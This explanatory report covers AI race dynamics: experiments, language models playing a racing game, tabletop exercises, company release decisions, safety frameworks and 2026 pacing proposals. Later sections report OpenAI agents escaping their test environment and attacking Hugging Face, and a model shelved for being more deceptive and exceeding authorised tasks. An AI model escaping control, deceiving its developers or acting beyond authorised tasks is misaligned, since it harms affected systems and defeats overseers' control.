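At a maximum risk of 10 per cent there is no dilemma, because both players do slightly better if both are unsafe. At 60 and 90 per cent, each player does best by matching the other's choice, as in a stag hunt. But players can also mix safe and unsafe moves within a race, which makes mutual safety hard to sustain. A single unsafe move in an otherwise safe race of nine rounds wins the prize, and at a maximum risk of 60 per cent it carries less than a 7 per cent chance of a setback.

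### What people chose

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured by which of six coin-flip gambles they chose, to predict unsafe play. The results supported neither prediction. In the main regressions, which cover 338 participants' choices from the second round on, people played unsafely about 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble made no significant difference.

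The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. This group played unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference is significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for age, sex, nationality and willingness to take risks. The groups also took part at different times, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group but only 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. It is therefore hard to say whether the lower risk led people to play unsafe more often.

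Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. They did not predict these exploratory findings in advance, and some could be due to chance.

Players tended to copy an opponent's unsafe move. If a player who had just played safe had a 50 per cent chance of playing unsafe next, seeing the opponent play unsafe would raise that chance to about 65 per cent. The kind of analysis the researchers had preregistered, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others, gives an estimate less than half as large that narrowly misses statistical significance. Influence can also run both ways. If B copies A and A is habitually unsafe, B's last move will predict A's next one even if A ignores B. The data suggest that some players copied their opponents, but they don't establish how strongly a typical player did.

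The evidence for the finding in the title, that falling behind makes people take more risks, is weaker. If both players had just played safe, being one step further behind would raise a 50 per cent chance of playing unsafe to about 57 per cent. This effect is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out how the player opened the race. For players who had just played unsafe, the estimate is reversed, with those further ahead more likely to play unsafe again. The experiment therefore only slightly supports Stafford and colleagues' prediction that a laggard will gamble. Older tournament experiments reviewed by Fernández Domingos and Han support it better. In those, people often took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the reward.

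Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. People might have chosen the unsafe move almost as often when playing alone, since it was faster and paid more in every round. The stakes were also only a few pounds, and participants who had a setback lost nothing they had owned before the race.

### A setback that spares the loser

The experiment is also a poor guide to shared catastrophe, because a setback hurts only a player who wins or ties. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that many real safety failures would harm others too.

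This rule protects the player in second place from setbacks. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the opponent always plays unsafe. A player who also always plays unsafe has an expected payoff of 6.8. A player who starts safe and then copies the opponent stays half a step behind, never faces a setback and has an expected payoff of 16.6. When Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies, starting safe and then copying was the only equilibrium at this level of risk. Being second would not protect a country from a shared catastrophe. The loser in the experiment also gains nothing when the winner has a setback, so the game cannot show how people behave when they could profit from a rival's failure.

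An experiment on shared catastrophe would need to give players something to lose as well as make the setback shared. In the invented race, suppose that a setback to either player wiped out both, and that the risks were independent. In the last round, B would expect 4.2 from playing safe and 23.8 from matching A. B has so little to lose that it should still match. If each player also began with 100 units, which any setback would destroy, B would expect 68.2 from playing safe and 64.7 from matching, so it should play safe. The experiment would also need to compare these players' choices with those of players whose failures hurt only themselves.

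### Language models in the same race

Researchers already use language models as stand-ins for people in experiments. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) tested whether that works for AI races by having seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the game against copies of themselves. They compared the first five rounds of each race with those of the human participants, and fitted a statistical model to each group to see which facts about the race best predicted a player's next move.

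| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Best predictor of the next move |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | Opponent's last move |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Opponent's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% | Maximum risk for two, opponent's last move for the third |

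On average, GPT-5.4-nano played almost like people, but the opponent's last move accounted for only 7 per cent of the predictive weight for GPT-5.4-nano, compared with 48 per cent for people. Even for people, Pham and colleagues' predictions were right only 54 per cent of the time, with safe and unsafe moves weighted equally, while guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. So the opponent's last move was the most useful clue to what people would do, but it didn't predict their moves very well.

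People also varied far more than most of the models. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three mostly safe patterns. A simulation that replaced people with copies of one model would therefore miss much of the variety that makes a real opponent hard to predict.

Some models responded to risk much more sharply than people did. Gemini 3 Flash always played unsafe at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, but did so 72 per cent of the time at 60 per cent and 54 per cent of the time at 90 per cent. Claude Opus 5 nearly always played unsafe at 10 per cent and almost never did at the higher levels. If two players are sure to act alike, as copies of one model may be, Claude's pattern is better than always playing safe or always playing unsafe, because mutual unsafe play earns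 more than mutual safe play only at 10 per cent. But a model could make the same moves by following a crude rule, such as avoiding large percentages, without calculating payoffs.

Pham and colleagues warn against reading strategy into the moves, because a model can give a valid move in every round while losing track of who is ahead. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 685 questions to test its understanding of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and always gave the correct payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out the current state of a race only 37 per cent of the time, the new state after a move 22 per cent of the time, and expected payoffs 17 per cent of the time.

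Qwen2.5-7B is not one of the seven models in the comparison, and larger, newer models may follow the game better. The check shows that a plausible series of moves is not evidence that a model understands the game, but it doesn't show that Claude or Gemini misunderstood the race.

The wording of the instructions also affected how the model played. Pham and colleagues retold the game to Qwen as several different stories and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories changed the model's play compared with a plain version when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe, although the rules were the same. The team didn't fully separate the choice of letter from other differences between runs, and the model failed a test of whether it understood this version, so the result shows little beyond sensitivity to wording.

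The prompt's description of the company's executive had a much larger effect. Changing it from the most cautious version to the most daring raised unsafe play by at least 50 percentage points in every model that Pham and colleagues tested this way. Among people, differences in measured risk appetite made almost no difference. The two results are not equivalent, because the description is closer to an order than to a personality trait. Still, whoever writes the prompt can largely decide whether a simulated race looks reckless.

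Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five copies of two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano between 84 and 87 per cent. Neither showed the steady rise in unsafe play with more rivals that several of the formal models would suggest. However, the payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players, so these races are not a clean test of that prediction.

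### Games with officials and experts

Tabletop exercises are less controlled than laboratory experiments but more realistic. Participants play governments or companies, discuss what to do in an unfolding crisis, and learn the consequences from a moderator. In Intelligence Rising, players represent states such as the United States and China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They can negotiate, impose sanctions or threaten force, none of which is possible in the laboratory game.

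TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation game played in Paris by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the team playing the United States had blocked all chip exports to China to hold back Chinese AI. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. The game illustrates how trying to win a race can lead to another kind of conflict, but it is weak evidence that a real export ban would do so, because the link between the ban and an invasion came from the game and its moderator. The session does show that experienced people quickly chose to act against their rival.

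The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has run a series of exercises about the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one scenario, which RAND ran four times, in which participants played the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. Because all the participants advised the same government, the exercise can show how officials argue about a rival, but not how two sides respond to each other's moves.

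In the exercises reported in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought that AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first called for a more aggressive American response, one that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Participants' recommendations also depended on how much time they thought was left to act, which depended on what they meant by AGI. This fits the difference between Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's over whether a latecomer can catch up. Officials who disagree about whether to race may therefore disagree mainly about what AGI is and what it would do, which no experiment with fixed payoffs can settle. The exercises don't establish that belief in a first-mover advantage caused the more aggressive recommendations, because people who already favoured a forceful response may have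 found such an advantage easier to believe in.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers facing a simulated AI crisis. These exercises can show how governments might handle an emergency, but since they did not concern a race, they provide little evidence about whether governments would hurry to deploy a system because a rival had one.

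A RAND scenario comes closer to a shared catastrophe. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a global pandemic. Even so, several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Because the script includes both the accident and the race, the exercises can test how officials respond after a catastrophe, but not whether the fear of one would have kept them from racing.

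## How AI companies act when rivals move first

In May 2021 Google announced LaMDA, a system that could hold a conversation on almost any subject, but for the next year and a half Google let the public try it only in small trials. OpenAI, then a much smaller company, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later, according to CNBC, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that wrong answers would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's, so the company was moving more cautiously. On 6 February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA.

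Google's technology can't have changed much in those ten weeks, so competition is the most likely reason the company changed its mind. Press reports from the time support this. The New York Times reported that managers had declared a "code red" in December, and that a later presentation proposed faster reviews and a higher tolerance for risk. The Times also reported that in March, two employees who reviewed AI products tried to stop the launch because they thought Bard's statements were inaccurate and dangerous. Their director reportedly removed the recommendation from their assessment, but she said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added further risks. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March and called it an experiment.

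Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine the day after Google announced Bard. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". Within ten days users were publishing long conversations in which the chatbot threatened them or declared its love, and on 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges. Microsoft found an important fault only after release. It fixed the worst of it within days, but a company can't count on doing that when a failure is catastrophic.

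The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders rushed ChatGPT out after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but, by its own account, had chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. So OpenAI hurried to beat a rival that was holding back, much as the United States built an atomic bomb to beat a German programme that had largely stopped. Anthropic began offering Claude in March 2023, about a year after training it, once rivals had released comparable systems. It explained that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had become smaller.

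### Telling competition from other causes of haste

Release dates alone are weak evidence that a company is reacting to its rivals, because AI companies release models so often. Suppose a company has three rivals, and each releases a major model once every eight weeks, at random. The chance that at least one rival has released a model in the past two weeks is 1 − (3/4)³, or 58 per cent. More than half of the company's releases would therefore come within two weeks after a rival's, even if it ignored its rivals.

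A company may hurry for reasons other than competition, such as a promise to investors, a scheduled launch event or a desire for revenue. The best evidence of competitive pressure is therefore a plan that changed after a rival moved, with both versions on record. Google's conduct in 2022 and 2023 comes close to that standard. Comparing how long companies test with and without a close rival would also help, but since 2022 the leading developers have nearly always had one.

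GPT-4o is harder to judge. OpenAI presented it on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests into one week to meet the launch date and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted to upstage Google, though any fixed date would have put the same pressure on the testers.

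In December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the model had been in development for many months and that the code red was not why it came out that week. Nobody can build a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in ten days, so Gemini 3 could at most have affected the release date and the final tests.

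### Shorter tests in 2025

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with a new model, o3. People who had worked on the tests blamed competition. One said testers had found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. The newspaper also reported that companies often tested an earlier version of a model than the one they released.

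OpenAI said that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that the versions it tested were essentially the same as those it released. The efficiency claim is partly reasonable, since testers can run many copies of a model at once and a shorter testing period doesn't necessarily mean less testing. But automation helps less with failures that nobody has thought to look for, because a person has to notice something odd and investigate it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to o3 for three weeks before its release and cautioned that it had done its evaluation in a relatively short time.

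The comparison with GPT-4 also exaggerates the effect of competition. OpenAI had never tested a model that capable and was developing its methods as it went. Later models often differed less from their predecessors, so some of the earlier work carried over. Still, a company that releases a model every few months can't test each one for six months unless the tests overlap or it falls behind.

Other companies released AI systems before publishing their safety results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the first document describing its safety tests about three weeks later. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a similar document on 20 August. Customers were therefore using both systems before outsiders could check what the companies had found. Late publication doesn't prove that a company tested late, and Google said it had tested Gemini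 before release.

### What safety frameworks say about rivals

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they look for and the safeguards they will apply if they find them. Several frameworks let a company take account of what its rivals do:

| Framework | How a rival's conduct matters |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | If a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
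| Meta, February 2025 | A model reaches the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so dangers that existing models already create count for less |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic no longer promises to halt on its own if its safeguards fall behind |

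In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind similarly cautioned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted comparable ones.

OpenAI's conditions require it to confirm that the rival's release has happened, acknowledge the change publicly, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". The last condition stops those safeguards from falling below the most careless company's, but lets them fall almost that far. If others adopted the same rule, one careless developer could lower the standard for all of them.

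If a rival releases a model with weak safeguards, how much danger OpenAI would add by relaxing its own depends on the kind of failure. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will use the least guarded model that is good enough, so if a rival already offers one, relaxing OpenAI's safeguards adds little danger. A system that escapes its developer's control is different, because each careless developer creates a separate danger. Suppose a rival's system has a 2 per cent chance of escaping and causing a catastrophe, and OpenAI's has an independent chance of 0.2 per cent with full safeguards and 2 per cent without them. The rival's recklessness would not excuse OpenAI for relaxing its safeguards, because doing so would raise the total risk from 2.2 to 4 per cent.

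In February 2026, Anthropic made the largest known change to a company's safety policy. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pausing if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. According to TIME, Anthropic now promised to delay development only if it believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is unusually clear evidence that rivals' conduct changed a company's policy, because the company itself gave that reason.

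The change may have made less difference in practice than on paper. If Anthropic would have abandoned its promise under pressure anyway, the change only made the company more honest about that. But the promise gave employees and outsiders a standard to hold Anthropic to, and it gave rivals a reason to expect restraint. In a stag hunt, that expectation can decide whether rivals hold back too.

A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and a justification for any material change. There should therefore be a public record when a company formally relaxes a safeguard because of a rival, but there may be none if it only spends less time looking for dangerous capabilities.

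### Releases that companies held back

Companies sometimes wait while rivals go ahead. On 11 July 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI was postponing a model whose weights it planned to publish, to run more safety tests. Weights are the internal values that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, the same day, but OpenAI still waited until 5 August to release its own.

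During that delay, OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with models other companies had already published. They found that it might slightly increase what open models could do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier, and OpenAI cited this among its reasons for going ahead. OpenAI still tested for longer despite its rivals' releases, but those releases made it easier for the model to pass.

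The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger counter-evidence. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had cancelled the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said it had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in tests of alignment, or how well a system's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

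A leading company therefore gave up a finished flagship product because of a safety test, even though it was racing its rivals. The loss was limited, however, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only on 3 September. It already had a new flagship on sale, and its customers waited at most about six weeks longer than planned for the next one. OpenAI also had self-interested reasons for caution. Its agents had attacked another company that summer, and a second failure could have brought lawsuits, regulation and a lower share price when it went public. A single case can't separate these motives from concern about safety, but it does rule out the simplest account, in which competition always overrides a bad test result.

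### The proposal to pace the frontier

That summer, a large group of OpenAI agents escaped the environment in which the company was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its work on frontier models, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). In early September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving because he thought both companies were racing towards systems they might be unable to control.

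Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his proposal four days later. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

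Amodei wanted companies to keep training models but to take enough time to make them safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they had. He thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, because current models are advanced enough to teach researchers how alignment fails. In 2023, when others called for a pause, he had seen little use for the extra time. His plan had three steps:

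| Step | What it involves | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts get the same kind of access as employees, and report on safety practices and incidents | Anthropic committed itself at once and has begun working with them |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Voluntary safety commitments, but no limit on speed |
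| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | The White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China |

The first step is the only one Anthropic promised to take alone, and it doesn't require the company to slow down. Amodei made the limits on speed depend on an agreement. One would expect this from a company that thinks restraint is worthwhile only if its rivals join in.

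Martin, a former US Treasury official, writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day. He says the companies are in "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", since none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. But if that assurance would be enough to make them slow down, they are in a stag hunt.

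The companies' statements suggest a stag hunt, but are weak evidence on their own. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and investors would judge them partly on how fast they progressed. AI shares fell in the days after Amodei's essay. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale, which is better evidence of sincerity because a delay has a financial cost. The political communication scholar David Karpf pointed out that Amodei did not delay Anthropic's sale.

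The companies also still had most of the work to do after agreeing in principle. Leicht and Singer (2026) note in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the companies had not settled what to limit. They could restrict the capabilities of models, the computing power used for research, or the share of resources that goes to new systems rather than to serving customers. A limit on computing power is probably the easiest to check, but a company could get round it by using its computers more efficiently. A limit on capabilities would address the danger more directly, but capabilities are harder to measure before a model exists.

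Leicht and Singer also explain why the companies need the government. An agreement between competitors to slow development may break antitrust law, which forbids rivals to restrict competition among themselves, and the president might use that law to stop them. Without legislation, a single large company could stay out of the agreement and leave almost as much risk as before. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could at least make cheating harder by shortening the time a firm can hide its progress.

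### China's lead as a limit

Under Amodei's proposal, companies in democracies could slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, he argued, the Chinese projects would run the same alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and if those projects escaped the risks, they could dominate democracies militarily. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises this condition.

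This condition strictly limits how much time pacing can gain. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and cut their speed by half, while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Chinese companies catch up after twelve months, during which the Americans make progress that would have taken six months at full speed. The Americans have therefore gained six months, the same as their original lead. If they cut their speed to a quarter, their rivals catch up after eight months and the gain is again six. To gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for, the United States would need to have a lead that long, persuade China to slow down, or hold China back.

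In July, Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic was urging tighter export controls, warning that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). If Anthropic was right, the leaders had little room to slow down unless the controls worked. But companies that catch up by copying would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down, so the lead might shrink more slowly than in the example.

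Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". A country can lead in the best models but trail in factories, drones or the number of organisations that use AI, and it isn't obvious which lead would decide a war. A very large American lead could also make China think it was running out of time to act, and tempt it to move first against Taiwan or American AI projects. Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about superintelligence. The limit on pacing therefore depends on uncertain estimates of how far ahead the United States is and how much that matters.

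The Trump administration rejected even this conditional slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said on 8 September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. President Trump posted his slogan that whoever wins AI wins. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) interpreted the post as a refusal to slow AI down, and *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with the president.

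China's foreign ministry called the proposal "fearmongering". Singer thinks this partly reflected opposition to American attempts to contain China's economy, and that Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Washington wouldn't slow down because it expected Beijing to carry on, and Beijing treated an American proposal for restraint as an attempt to hold it back. We can't tell from these reactions how China would respond to an American offer of a slowdown that both sides could verify, because the administration didn't make one.

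### Whether the leaders were protecting themselves

Critics who cared little about China objected that the companies would be writing their own rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race, had just posted two profitable quarters in a row and was about to go public. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties on banks. Mills reports a further doubt about the evaluators, because some of them have close ties to the AI industry and draw on the same funders.

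Whether pacing would protect the leaders depends on its design. If a rule limits every company to the same rate of progress, a company that starts a year behind stays behind. If it limits only companies at the frontier, the others can catch up, as the weaker firm does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A leader that wanted mainly to protect its profits would support the first rule and oppose the second, so the companies' choice between them would be better evidence of their motives than their essays are.

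The writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for doing too little. Amodei's strategy, a "race to the top", is to adopt responsible practices that rivals then copy, for instance because job candidates ask about them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that this works best for a company in the lead and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore pulling its rivals into a race to build faster as well as a race to the top, and that its safety practices are not nearly good enough to make up for the added speed. The disagreement depends on how dangerous the systems would be with Anthropic's best practices in place. Spreading those practices matters more than a few months of acceleration if the remaining danger is small, but not if it is large.

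### The White House Accord

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Under the terms that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, described in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026), each company sets up internal controls and ways of detecting problems, reviews its own risks, brings in outside auditors and evaluators, and has its board independently examine the auditors' reports. Zuckerberg called this "a start" that the whole industry could accept.

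The Accord is voluntary, and *Self-policing, internal checks* (Hindustan Times, 2026) explains that the companies write the controls themselves. The Accord does not limit how fast a company may develop AI, how much computing power it may use or how often it may release a model. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

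The Accord originally had no deadlines. A government task force on AI, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, adopted its charter in October and met the six companies on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the dates they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company has undertaken |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
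| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is keeping to the Accord |

The planned controls are meant to monitor the alignment of models in critical areas and keep them from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That description fits the Hugging Face attack fairly closely, so the companies have at least aimed the controls at a kind of failure that has already happened.

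The wording gives the companies a lot of discretion. Each must hire an auditor by the end of the year, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every deadline and release several models before its auditor reports on any of them. The board meeting is a goal rather than a requirement. The minimum standards are internal, so they may differ from company to company, and a company that wants to move quickly has a reason to set them low.

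The Accord could still slow some releases, because a company whose own standards required a model to pass an alignment test would have to hold the model back if it failed, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. But a company that passed its tests could go as fast as it liked, which is why Gan's model predicts that the race will continue under the Accord. The Accord also does little about the fear of being overtaken. An auditor can tell a company's board whether the company has kept its promises, but this would reassure rivals only if they learned the result too, and none of the promises concerns the pace of development.

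Amodei returned to the subject in November, calling for legislation with five elements. Three (risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators) resemble parts of the Accord or of Anthropic's existing practice. The other two are speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a wider effort to pace the frontier. Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei now argued that the United States had enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and had other ways of restraining China, and he asked Congress to pass three bills for that purpose. By then the five elements were a proposal to lawmakers, and the companies had not agreed to limit their speed.

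### What people say about slowing down

Surveys generally find that the public would accept slower progress in exchange for safety. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, surveyed 3,128 US adults in April and May 2025. Eighty per cent said that the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, commissioned a poll of 2,000 US adults. Sixty-four per cent said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proved safe and controllable.

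Neither question included the possibility that a rival might carry on. Someone can want AI to develop more slowly and still oppose slowing down alone, as Amodei does. The Gallup question comes closer to the dilemma because it mentions a downside, but respondents might take that to mean delayed medical advances rather than a Chinese lead. Almost anyone would want the second poll's condition, proof of safety, to be met if there were no downside.

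AI researchers are more divided. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. About 35 per cent of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 27 per cent chose the current rate and 38 per cent a faster one. Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they had no reason to fear being overtaken, yet most still did not choose a slower rate. The survey predates the events that alarmed Amodei and Pachocki, and the same researchers might answer differently now.

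The best-known evidence from 2026 about company staff is a petition for the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", signed by nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies. That is a large number for a public statement about their employers' industry, but the signatories aren't a representative sample, since they don't include anyone who disagreed or was afraid to sign. They also asked for the means to slow down together, so an employee could sign and still think their own company should keep racing until those tools exist.

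To measure views on the dilemma itself, a survey would have to ask the same people whether their country or company should slow down if its rivals do, and whether it should slow down if they don't. People who answered yes to the first question and no to the second would cooperate if they were assured that rivals would too, like the hunters in a stag hunt. People who answered no to both would race even if they trusted their rivals to slow down, so better verification would not change their minds.

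## Military adoption of unreliable AI

Armed forces face a harsher form of the pressure on AI companies, because their competitor may try to destroy them. The speed of an enemy's attack limits how long they have to decide on a response. If a radar detects a missile 90 kilometres away, approaching at 1.5 kilometres a second, and an interceptor needs 20 seconds to launch and reach it, the defenders have 40 seconds to decide whether to fire. If the missile flew twice as fast, they would have only 10. Beyond some speed, people can't decide in time, and the defenders must either let a machine decide or go undefended.

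Militaries also have little data for testing AI, because battles are rare and the next enemy may fight differently from the last. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, points out in Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) that developers can test self-driving cars on public roads, but no military test can really reproduce what an enemy will do. Enemies also search for weaknesses, as the program that learned to beat KataGo did. A failure that occurs once in a million ordinary uses may occur in every battle once an enemy knows how to cause it.

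### Superiority and security

In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Danzig argues that having better technology than every rival does not make a country secure, because superior weapons may deter attacks but not accidents. He expects complex, opaque and novel technologies to lead to accidents, sabotage and unforeseen interactions, so the United States will sometimes lose control of what it creates. Other countries also tend to acquire a new military technology soon after its inventor does, and many of them will spend less on safety. Their accidents could then harm the United States, since an escaped virus or AI system can cross borders.

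The conditions for matching a rival leave out the risk that a country that builds a fragile system first may later face the same system, used by someone less careful. When Jason Matheny headed the US intelligence agencies' advanced research organisation, he used a checklist that addressed this risk. Before starting a programme, managers considered how long a major competitor would need to turn the technology into a weapon, and whether the United States would regret having developed it if someone leaked, stole or copied it.

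Danzig doubts that a "human in the loop", a person who must approve each use of force, provides much protection. That person usually sees the battle through the same computers that recommend the shot. If the software mistakes builders carrying pipes for fighters with rocket launchers, the operator may have neither the time nor the independent information to notice. Danzig therefore advises designing systems so that their failures do less damage, planning for accidents, and working with adversaries on common reporting systems and contingency plans.

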